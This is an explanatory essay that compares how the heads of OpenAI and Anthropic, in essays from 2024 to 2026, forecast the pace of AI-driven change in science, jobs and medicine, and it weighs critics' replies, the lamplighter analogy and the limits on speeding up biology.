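# How the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have described society's pace of change, from 2024 on

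## The essays, their authors and the terms they use

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes a rival AI system, Claude. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the two men published four essays on their own websites about what more capable AI would do to science, work and everyday life. In each essay the author predicts very fast discovery. He also says, to a degree that differs between essays, that much will stay recognizable, from family life to the wish to do something useful. Each essay therefore contains at least two answers to the question of how fast society will change, and quoting only one misrepresents the author's view.

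Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a research lab. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a little over two years later Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, put the number of weekly users above 300 million. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he moved from biology to AI in 2014 because he had decided that AI would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He worked at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. He writes in most detail about biology and neuroscience, where he has professional experience, and calls himself an "informed amateur" on economic development.

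Altman and Amodei both gain if people think well of AI. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as pictured in Puel (2026), *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of Amodei's latest essay. OpenAI ran its first television advertisement during the Super Bowl and explained it in *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, which borrows the title of an Altman essay. Amodei raised the problem of self-interest himself in 2024, when he wrote that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns.

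### The four essays and their sequels

- "The Intelligence Age", by Altman, carries the date 23 September 2024. It forecasts fast discovery alongside jobs that change slowly, and the press mostly picked up one line, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, as Morris (2024) did in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*. It is short. The artist Ben Grosser printed it on five pages three days later and blacked out most of the text, leaving phrases such as "much more" and "better with scale", for *The Intelligence Age Altman Redacted by Grosser* (2024).
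- "Machines of Loving Grace", by Amodei, followed in October 2024. Krohn (2024), in *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia*, gives its length as 15,000 words. It covers physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and government, and work and meaning.
- "Three Observations", which Altman posted on 9 February 2025, runs to about 1,200 words on the economics of AI and on daily life in the short run.
- "The Gentle Singularity", again by Altman, dates from 10 June 2025. In about 1,700 words it argues that the great change has already begun and will feel manageable to the people living through it.

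The difference in length affects how readers can test these claims. Amodei usually shows some of his reasoning, so a reader can object to a particular step. Altman often makes a forecast in one sentence without an argument, which leaves little to examine except the exact wording.

The main sequels came in 2026. In January, Amodei (2026) turned from the benefits of AI to its risks, including job losses, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called it a sequel to the 2024 essay, and Amodei presents the two as a pair. On 30 November 2026, both chief executives published statements within hours of each other, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei's statement, about 4,000 words long, proposes laws to slow the most advanced AI development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,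 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes it as the second part of an essay from September. OpenAI's statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, was published under the names of Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has published a series of articles under the heading *Intelligence Age*, on subjects such as the future of the firm. The series is separate from Altman's 2024 essay of a similar name.

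### What Amodei means by powerful AI

Amodei's best-known forecast is that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine will fit into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives, whenever that is. Everything therefore hangs on the definition, which Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, gives as six properties of an AI model:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
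2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, and it does so more skilfully than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
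4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design new ones for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software or the slowness of the physical world may hold the copies back.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups of copies specially trained for particular jobs.

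Amodei summarizes such a system as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The fifth property, the number and speed of the copies, matters at least as much as the first, intelligence, which most of the debate is about. One tireless Nobel-level researcher working at human speed would be valuable to a single laboratory. A million of them working at 10 to 100 times human speed would do between 10 million and 100 million years of expert thinking each calendar year, minus any time they spend waiting for the world to respond.

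A system must have every property in the definition to meet it, so it can excel in one respect and still fall short. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dated from 1859. This matched one of Amodei's examples under the first property, but the rest of the list, including novels and week-long projects, has to be checked separately. Amodei also doesn't specify a test or say who would judge the results. The terms "smarter" and "most relevant fields" are loose enough that two honest people could disagree by a year or more about when a system met the definition.

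The expected start of the 5-to-10-year period has shifted slightly. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, though he allowed that it might take much longer, and he then simply assumed that it would come reasonably soon. If it arrived in 2026, the period would end between 2031 and 2036. In June 2026 Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still expected powerful AI only after another year or two of steady progress, which moves the end to between 2032 and 2038. Three months later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", apparently counting from the day of writing. For now the two ways of counting give nearly the same dates. But if powerful AI took until 2035, the period in the 2024 forecast would only be beginning, while the one in the September 2026 essay would have about a year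 left.

Amodei repeated the same definition in "The Adolescence of Technology", saying that this was also the level of AI whose risks to civilization worried him. His hopes of 2024 and his warnings of 2026 therefore concern the same kind of AI.

### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

Altman prefers the older term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Amodei says he dislikes. In "Three Observations" Altman concedes that the term is "weakly defined" and uses it to mean a system that can handle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields. A footnote adds that he does not mean to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. The term had a contractual meaning as well as a scientific one, and Altman evidently expected journalists to seize on his use of it.

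Altman's description of AGI requires human-level ability in many fields, a much lower bar than the Nobel-level ability in most fields that Amodei requires of powerful AI. Altman also doesn't mention speed or millions of copies. These differences explain why Altman could speak of "something close to AGI" as already there in June 2025, while Amodei was still waiting for powerful AI a year later.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human across most kinds of thinking. Altman uses the word freely but does not define it in "The Gentle Singularity", where he calls OpenAI a superintelligence research company. He makes its meaning slightly less clear by writing that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. He seems to mean that ChatGPT has wide reach, since his next sentence is about the hundreds of millions of people who rely on it. The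 remark should not be read as a claim that superintelligence had arrived, because the essay opens by saying that humanity is close to building it.

A singularity is a period in which technology improves so fast that life afterward is hard to predict beforehand. Amodei and Altman use the word for very different speeds. Amodei uses it for a scenario he rejects, in which a superior intelligence builds on itself and transforms the world within seconds or days. He objects that someone has to build the hardware and that biological experiments take time. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman uses the word for a slower change that "happens bit by bit", with people getting used to each wonder before the next one comes. Amodei contrasts the singularity with a century of medical progress in a decade, but Altman's use of the word would cover that too, so some of their apparent disagreement is only about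 vocabulary.

### Complementary factors and diffusion

Two terms from economics help to explain why both authors expect some things to move slowly even with very capable AI.

A complementary factor is something besides intelligence that a result needs, such as experiments, data, energy, legal approval or people's consent. Amodei borrows the idea from the study of production. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. He proposes asking how much faster or better a task gets done when more intelligence goes in and everything else stays fixed, and he calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence. The economics blog Marginal Revolution chose this passage from the essay to quote in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024).

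Suppose a drug study takes twelve months, with one month spent thinking and eleven spent waiting to see how the animals respond. An AI that does the thinking a hundred times faster would finish the study in a little over eleven months, saving about 8% of the time. To save more, it would have to find a way to use fewer animals, shorten the wait, or avoid the study altogether. One of the main disagreements between the two sides of this debate is how often a very intelligent system could do that.

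Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version into general use. It can lag far behind invention, and an essay that refers to "progress" can easily blur the two. When Altman observes in June 2025 that most people are not yet talking to AI all day, he is describing diffusion, and readers can infer little from it about what the best systems could do at the time. In "Three Observations" he compares AI with the transistor, a scientific discovery that spread through almost all of the economy until people stopped thinking about it. Similarly, a cure may exist in a laboratory decades before a rural clinic can hand it out, so a forecast of when it will be discovered is not a forecast of when patients will get it.

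### Three questions to put to each essay

Amodei and Altman describe speed-ups in different fields, even where their figures are similar. Amodei describes 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine happening in 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. In "The Gentle Singularity" Altman considers what would follow if AI researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, a speed-up of 10 or 120 times, but he presents this as a hypothetical. Faster research does not necessarily make hospitals or parliaments work faster.

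A continuity claim is a statement that some part of life or of public institutions will stay much as it is now. It means little without a time span. Altman has made two similar claims about different periods. In February 2025 he wrote that life would go on mostly the same "in the short run", and that people would mostly spend their time in 2025 as they had in 2024. In June he wrote that "in the most important ways, the 2030s may not be wildly different."

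Altman's February claim covers about eleven months, and only an upheaval would have proved it wrong. His June claim extends to the end of 2039 and is hedged with "may". The February claim is about how people fill their days, while the June claim is about love of family, creativity, games and swimming in lakes. Someone could readily accept the first and think the second reckless, or accept both and still expect most present jobs to vanish. Altman follows the February claim by predicting "huge" long-term changes to society and the economy, and the June claim by saying that the 2030s are likely to be unlike any earlier time in other very important ways. Quoting "mostly the same" as his view of the coming decades applies a one-year forecast to ten years or more.

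Altman and Amodei both state some of the conditions on their forecasts openly. Altman writes that abundant intelligence and energy could bring almost anything else, but he adds a large condition, "good governance", in a parenthesis. His path to widely shared superintelligence begins with solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people really want over the long term. Amodei states his condition at the start of "Machines of Loving Grace", which sets out to describe the world "if everything goes *right*".

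Amodei's essay is hard to classify because it forecasts what AI could do in a world that has avoided the worst risks, but gives no odds that the world will avoid them. He calls its contents guesses, but also predictions that he means earnestly. In 2026 he described the essay as an attempt to lay out a "dream", and it can fairly be called either a prediction or a dream. Altman can also blur the two within a single sentence. In February 2025 he wrote that anyone in 2035 "should be able to" command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. "Should" might mean that he expects this to happen or that he thinks it would be just, and the essay supports either reading.

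## September 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age" on fast discovery and slow-changing jobs

In 2021, three and a half years before "The Intelligence Age", Altman expected AI to change society far more than he did in the later essay. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021), he forecast that software would take over more and more of people's work and that the price of many kinds of labor would fall toward zero. Power would shift from wage earners to owners of companies and land. He warned that most people would end up worse off than they already were if public policy did not adapt.

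### The 2021 plan for sharing the wealth

Moore's Law is the observation that, for decades, computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. Altman asked readers to imagine the cost of housing, education, food and clothing halving at the same pace. Something that cost $100 would then cost about $3 after ten years. He reasoned that labor drives costs at many levels of the supply chain. If robots build a house from materials found on the site, using solar power, the owner pays little more than the cost of renting the robots. Robots made by other robots will be cheap to rent.

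Dave Karpf, a critic of Silicon Valley's forecasts, replied that labor is not the main cost in the markets Altman picked. He blamed high house prices on zoning rules, short-term rentals and rich investors, and pointed out that university fees kept rising while professors' salaries did not. Altman partly concedes the point about housing, since he described robots building on "land you already own" and expected land itself to rise in value.

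Altman's plan relied partly on falling prices, but people with no income can't afford even cheap goods, so he also proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and private landowners would pay it, in cash, 2.5% of the value of their land. The fund would pay every citizen over 18 each year in dollars and shares. Altman preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore.

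Altman estimated that the payment would be about $13,500 a year after a decade. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years, then subtracted 15% because the tax would lower their value, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or roughly $13,600 for each of 250 million adults. Company values had doubled about that fast over the past century, so the calculation doesn't depend on an AI boom, though faster growth would increase the payment.

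Altman thought institutions would need to be redesigned for the coming change. He wrote that policies that ignored it would fail for the same reason that feudal principles would fail today. He suggested a constitutional amendment to stop people from voting themselves ever larger payments, and a gradual start, with the full 2.5% applying only once the economy had grown by half. A year later he discussed the plan with a tax expert in GovAI's webinar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*. OpenAI returned to the idea in a 2026 policy paper that, according to Fortune (2026), proposes a public wealth fund that would pay its returns directly to citizens.

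### Superintelligence in "a few thousand days"

*The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), published in September 2024, leaves out the earlier tax plan and makes bigger forecasts. The most famous one is heavily hedged. Altman wrote that it is "possible" that superintelligence will arrive in "a few thousand days (!)", that it may take longer, and that he is confident it will come. If "a few thousand" means 2,000 to 5,000 days, or about five and a half to just under fourteen years, the range runs from March 2030 to June 2038.

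In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler asked ChatGPT to date Altman's forecast and got 11 December 2032, which takes "a few thousand" to mean exactly 3,000. He added that anything under 10,000 days might count, which would extend the forecast to February 2052. Since Altman allows that it may take longer, and does not define superintelligence here either, no particular date could prove him wrong. Still, the sentence shows that the head of OpenAI thought superintelligence could plausibly arrive within the working life of most of his readers.

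Altman summarizes his argument for it in 15 words. He says that deep learning worked, that it "got predictably better with scale", and that people put more and more resources into it. Deep learning is the method of training large artificial neural networks on data, and scale here means more data and more computing power, or "compute". Altman says that humanity has found an algorithm that can learn any distribution of data, or more precisely the rules that produce the data. Larger training runs capture more of those rules, so the systems get better at helping people with hard problems. At some point, which Altman puts "further down the road", the systems also help to build their own successors, which is the beginning of recursive self-improvement.

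Altman's evidence doesn't establish his date for superintelligence. A company can use a steady relationship between compute and performance to estimate roughly how much better its next model will be at something it knows how to measure. But that relationship can't be used to work out how much better a model must become to count as superintelligent, and Altman offers no measure of that. The improvement also depends on somebody continuing to pay for it, as the last part of the fifteen words implies. As Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* pointed out, OpenAI was then closing an investment round of about $6 billion, which gave Altman a good reason to describe the payoff as enormous. Axios also reported that many technical experts doubted whether OpenAI's approach could "solve the remaining problems" on its own. AI has improved a great deal since then, which supports Altman's view of the direction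 of progress but doesn't settle the date.

Altman promises "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics". He says that such triumphs will come incrementally and "eventually become commonplace", but gives no more specific date. He is a little more specific about smaller changes, saying that AI assistants will "soon" coordinate a person's medical care and that within "the next couple of decades" people will do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents.

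### Slow-changing jobs

Altman discusses work in one sentence near the end. He says AI could soon change labor markets significantly, for better and for worse, but that "most jobs will change more slowly than most people think". He adds that he has no fear that people will run out of things to do, even if those things don't look like "real jobs" today.

The middle part is the essay's main continuity claim, and it is vague. Altman compares the speed of change with what most people think, without saying what they think. If they expect their jobs to be unrecognizable in five years, the claim would hold whether the change took ten years or fifty. It also covers only "most jobs", so it would still be true if a third of all jobs vanished quickly while the rest changed slowly. Newport reports that in 2026 Altman said he was "delighted" to be wrong about an AI "jobs apocalypse", but this can't have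 been the forecast he had in mind.

Altman cites no historical evidence for the claim, but there is some. A job can last for decades after a machine is able to do its central task, as *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2023) shows in a study of the American telephone company AT&T. Operators who connected calls by hand once made up more than half of the company's workforce. Inventors had built mechanical switches in the 1880s, but AT&T began to install them only in the late 1910s, and it took nearly a century to automate this one function. Operators were tied into almost everything else the company did, so replacing them meant changing the rest of the business.

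At the end of the sentence, Altman says that people will have things to do, but not that they will be paid for them. In 2021 he had said much the same about future jobs, that many would not create a lot of economic value as people measure it today, and he concluded that people would need another source of income. He again describes unfamiliar jobs in the 2024 essay but does not mention the need for other income.

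### What happened to the lamplighters

Altman closes by writing that people a few centuries ago would have thought many of today's jobs "trifling wastes of time", yet "nobody is looking back at the past, wishing they were a lamplighter". He adds that a lamplighter who could see the modern world would find its prosperity unimaginable, and that the world a hundred years from now would seem just as unimaginable to people today.

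The lamplighter example shows that people born after a job has gone seldom want it back, and that they find other work nobody had foreseen. Anyone who expects permanent mass unemployment has to explain why AI will be different. But the people in the example who don't miss the job never had it. Altman also moves the lamplighter straight from his own time to the present, skipping the years when the man would have had to find other work.

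The writer Erik Hoel objects in *In the Light of Victory, He Himself Shall Disappear* (2025) that lamplighters are a particularly bad example of a job happily lost, because the public adored them. Charles Dickens wrote a play about one, an 1854 bestseller had a lamplighter as its rescuer, and parents taught their children to say "God bless the lamplighter!" Robert Louis Stevenson hated the electric light that replaced gas and called it "a lamp for a nightmare". Hoel argues more broadly that progress always involves some loss, even in something as minor as the color of street lighting.

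This doesn't refute Altman's sentence if it is read literally. Enjoying the sight of a lamplighter is different from wanting to be one, and Stevenson was complaining more about the light than about anyone's wages, though he also wrote a poem in which a child hopes to go round with the lamplighter when he is older. Hoel's argument is stronger against the sentence's underlying assumption that greater prosperity settles whether a loss was worth it. The political writer Curtis Yarvin attacked the same assumption on different grounds. According to Jeff Giesea's summary in *The world needs to talk about the Lamplighter Problem*, Yarvin thinks it is better to be a lamplighter than to live idly on welfare, and wants society to create traditional craft jobs on purpose.

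Lamplighters resisted the loss of their work. On 24 April 1907 those in New York went on strike and left Manhattan's 25,000 gaslights unlit, as the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey recounts in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*. In Verviers, Belgium, they smashed the new electric lamps. The work could support a large family and even send the oldest boy to high school, according to a journalist quoted in Sunday Magazine's *The Descent of Lamp-Lighting*. Giesea says that some lamplighters retrained as electrical workers and others found industrial or municipal jobs, but he gives no source.

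Telephone operators left better records than lamplighters, Altman's example of a vanished job. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities that automated their exchanges at different times and followed individual women from one census to the next. Young women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices and services were hiring. But women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely ten years later to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Altman's comparison fits the younger women but doesn't account for the operators' losses.

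The losses can also last for more than one generation. Frey notes that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages for the lower-paid stagnated or fell. Those wages eventually recovered, but somebody who started work in 1770 would have died by then.

The lamps themselves changed at different speeds in different places. New York got its first electric street lamps in 1880, but lamplighters became unnecessary only when the city could switch the lamps on and off from a substation, starting in 1904. In Britain, the number of gas street lamps was still growing in the early 1930s, according to McNeill, and the energy company Centrica dates the end of the main changeover to 1968. Not all British lamplighters kept their jobs until then, because clockwork timers let a much smaller team look after the remaining gas lamps.

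The lamplighter comparison is less comforting the faster a job disappears. If a job takes eighty years to disappear, most of the people in it can stay until they retire, and young people choose other work, but if it takes ten, a large share of workers lose their living in mid-career. The comparison therefore depends on Altman's earlier claim that most jobs will change slowly, for which he gives no argument.

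### Chips, energy and the absence of government

Altman names some complementary factors, writing that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". He argues that wide access to AI requires cheap and abundant compute, which requires many chips and a lot of electricity. If the world builds too little, he warns, AI will become "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. He says nothing more about human will and doesn't mention the people who have to do the building. By March 2026, however, OpenAI was working with construction unions to bring in more skilled workers, Fortune (2026) reported.

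The warning about war and wealth is the darkest passage in the essay, and Altman's remedy is to increase the supply of AI. That would make AI cheaper and so available to more people, but it would do little about ownership, which had worried him in 2021. Everyone might be able to afford an AI assistant while most of the profits went to the shareholders of a few companies. His 2021 essay had argued that "we need technology to create more wealth, and policy to fairly distribute it."

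Altman also writes as if intelligence and energy were nearly enough by themselves. He describes intelligence as the ability to generate great ideas and energy as "the ability to make them happen". Temple (2024), writing in *MIT Technology Review*, applies this idea to climate change. He points out that nuclear plants, solar farms, wind turbines and batteries already exist and could together clean up the power supply, yet fossil fuels generate 60% of American electricity. Owners don't want to write off plants that work, neighbors object to new wind farms, and the law lets power companies pollute the air without paying for it. A better idea from an AI would face the same obstacles.

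Temple's main argument doesn't depend on his remark that AI had yet to do more than plagiarize journalism and help students cheat, which was harsh in 2024 and is out of date now. He grants that cheaper clean technology makes the politics easier, and very cheap clean power might persuade some owners to scrap a working coal plant early. So AI could speed up the change considerably, but how much depends on permits, sunk investments and public consent, none of which Altman lists.

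"The Intelligence Age" does not contain the words "government", "policy", "tax" or "law". Altman writes that "we" must build infrastructure, act wisely and start work on reducing harms, but he does not say whether "we" means OpenAI, the United States or humanity. But he was thinking about governments that month. Temple mentions reports that he had just met White House officials to argue for data centers that might need the power of five nuclear reactors. Siegler read the essay as a call for governments to help with chips and energy, timed for the United Nations debate that opened the day after it was published.

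Altman makes no prediction about democratic institutions in 2024, but this doesn't imply that he expects them to carry on unchanged. In 2021 he had said outright that they needed rebuilding. OpenAI has since returned to the subject. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on the company's Intelligence Age blog, asks how free society should be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency.

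## October 2024: how Amodei arrives at a century of biology in five to ten years

"Machines of Loving Grace", published the month after "The Intelligence Age", assumes that powerful AI exists and estimates that it would speed up biology roughly tenfold. Amodei bases this estimate on a general account of where extra intelligence helps and a rough count of how often biologists make major discoveries. The general account is fairly easy to accept, but the forecast depends mostly on the count, which is much shakier.

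### Between instant transformation and almost no effect

Amodei rules out an overnight singularity because hardware and experiments take time, and intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the opposite view, that the pace of progress already depends on real-world data and social obstacles, so better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He doesn't think this view is crazy. In a footnote, he says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised it as a serious concern, though he doubts that either fully holds it.

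Amodei replies that he can think of hundreds of scientific and even social problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster, especially if they could also direct teams and order materials. He doesn't list them, but the view he is answering is so extreme that a few good cases would be enough to refute it. A milder version of that view is harder to dismiss. Cowen responded to the essay that legal and institutional constraints, and human imperfections generally, limit progress more than Amodei thinks, so he expects it to be slower. Zvi Mowshowitz collected this response and many others in *AI #86*, an October 2024 issue of his weekly AI newsletter.

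Amodei thinks the truth is a "messy admixture" of the two extremes that varies from task to task. He describes this variation in terms of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much additional intelligence would help with a given task. Progress in physics has depended almost entirely on clever people, yet one more clever physicist may add little today if the field is short of data. A proof in pure mathematics needs hardly anything except thought and computing power, so extra intelligence continues to help. The closest existing work that Amodei knows of is economists' research on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and on the less visible investments in skills and reorganization that firms must make before such technologies are much use to them.

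### The five limiting factors

Amodei offers a list, which he calls a guess, of what limits intelligence or has to accompany it:

- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last. A cancer cure may therefore have a minimum development time that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. A superintelligent physicist might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
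- Intrinsic complexity. Some systems are chaotic, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, and even an extremely powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- Constraints from humans. These include the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's unwillingness to change their habits and the behavior of governments. Amodei's examples of technologies that work but that regulation or misplaced fear has held back are nuclear power, supersonic flight and elevators.
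- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

Suppose the error in a forecast of a chaotic system doubles every day. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by roughly a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days.

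The other four constraints apply to any agent, but human constraints, such as a law on clinical trials, only slow down an AI that respects them. Amodei says that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that an unaligned one belongs in a discussion of risks. Zvi calls this assuming a can opener, after the joke about an economist on a desert island who plans to open his tinned food by assuming he has one. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the essay to describing the marvelous things people could do with nuclear explosions if they could shape them at will. Both comments are fair, though Amodei states the assumption openly. The assumption also means that part of the forecast's moderate speed comes from the AI's good behavior rather than from limits on its abilities.

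Most of the limits also loosen over time. More intelligence might make it possible to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals. It might also help people build the larger accelerator, improve the clinical trial system, or create new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Amodei expects the other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less as it finds ways around them, though physical laws stay absolute. He says the key question is how fast this happens and in what order. His list of five factors can't answer that, because it is compatible with either a twofold or a hundredfold speed-up in biology, so he needs a separate argument for his number.

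### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei envisions AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, controls laboratory robots, invents new methods and tells people what to do, much as a professor directs graduate students. Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for them, arguing that it can analyze their data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei says they are thinking of AI only as a tool, which he calls the most common misconception he encounters.

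Amodei's estimate starts from a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, that arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR, which edits genes, or optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. Ten a year for 5 to 10 years gives 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take biologists 50 to 100 years.

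He gives several reasons for thinking that a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back:

- A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill and not a lengthy random search.
- Scientists could often have made them years earlier. Bacteria use CRISPR as part of their immune system, and Amodei says that biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see its use for general gene editing.
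- Successful projects are often small and scrappy, or begin as afterthoughts, so massive funding doesn't seem to be what matters.
- Many, perhaps most, of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

These observations support high returns to intelligence but don't come close to establishing a factor of ten. The same people might make several major discoveries because early success brought them better laboratories and students. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA in 1987 but worked out its role in immunity only in the 2000s, partly by matching the stretches between the repeats to viral DNA, which other scientists first had to sequence. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked some of the evidence, so the 25-year delay was partly due to serial dependence and only partly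 to a failure of imagination.

The arithmetic also has a gap. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old speed, overall progress is 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring about 27. To reach 50 to 100 years, the rest of biology has to speed up too. Amodei addresses this by saying that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" the major discoveries, and nearly half of the forecast depends on that claim.

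Amodei calls the result the "compressed 21st century", meaning that the progress human scientists would have made in biology by 2100 arrives within 5 to 10 years. He expects nearly all natural infectious disease to become preventable or treatable, and most cancer to disappear. He also expects cures for most genetic disease, prevention of Alzheimer's and a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 years. He applies the same timescale to neuroscience and guesses that most mental illness can probably be cured, but he doesn't expect human minds to be uploaded into computers in that period.

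Some of these predictions go beyond what a century of present trends would bring. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and says that reductions of 95% or more seem possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% after 50 years and 87% after 100, and would take about 148 years to fall by 95%. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century mainly because fewer children died, as Amodei acknowledges, whereas doubling it again would require doctors to slow aging itself. He argues that smooth trends are often made of very different parts, which is true of many trends but gives little reason to expect this one to continue.

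### What slows down the laboratory

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty treats Amodei's essay as a "rallying cry" and asks what would have to change in the laboratory. Nearly all experiments in molecular biology involve copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells, which takes up to a week because each of several steps takes a few hours to a day. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best, and a human cell about once a day.

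McCarty also suggests a way around one limit, the time it takes to grow DNA in *E. coli*. He estimates that using an organism that grows twice as fast could save a day or two per experiment, and the salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes. Researchers might also stop using organisms for this step altogether. Cheaper materials would help too, but the price of making one letter of DNA, which fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, has not fallen since 2020.

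Other obstacles are harder to plan for. Biologists can't reliably predict whether *E. coli* will make a working protein from a given plant gene, so they have to try it. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing for six months before his laboratory traced the failures to a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket. More intelligence might have helped find the fault sooner, but only if a person or robot had noticed an oily film on the dish.

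Amodei cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as his proof of principle for AI in biology, though he grants that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, from 2026, explains how unusual that domain was. DeepMind had a huge bank of clean, standardized data that structural biologists had collected over decades, and a clearly defined output that was easy to check. Cancer, by contrast, is more than 200 diseases with no equivalent data bank, and measuring the contents of a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell evolve. Martin Borch Jensen, the founder of Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will get stuck on "questions that require us to generate data that we can't scale". Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, said that robots still struggle with biological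 bench work because it involves constant small decisions based on faint signals.

Both men run companies that collect biological data, so they have some reason to stress how scarce it is. But they would also benefit if investors believed that AI could transform their field, which makes their caution more credible. Neither rejects a large speed-up outright. When asked whether AI will cure cancer, Eric Kelsic of Dyno Therapeutics said no, but he answered "Absolutely yes" when he turned to whether it would be a critical part of curing all disease. This fits Amodei's framework, in which intelligence is one factor among several, though Kelsic didn't commit to 5 to 10 years or any other period.

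### Clinical trials in about a year

Amodei concedes that clinical trials involve a lot of needless bureaucracy, but he attributes much of their slowness to the weak effects of the drugs being tested. The average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to be sure it helps. As a rule of thumb, halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. A drug that works very well can be tested on fewer patients and can use a faster approval track.

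Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators approved in nine months and, in his view, arguably should have approved in about two. From this he estimates a delay of about a year per drug, from start to finish. If researchers test many drugs at once and each needs only "a few tries", three tries would take about three years, which is within his five to ten years. AI might also reduce the number of tries needed by producing better cell and animal models, or even simulations.

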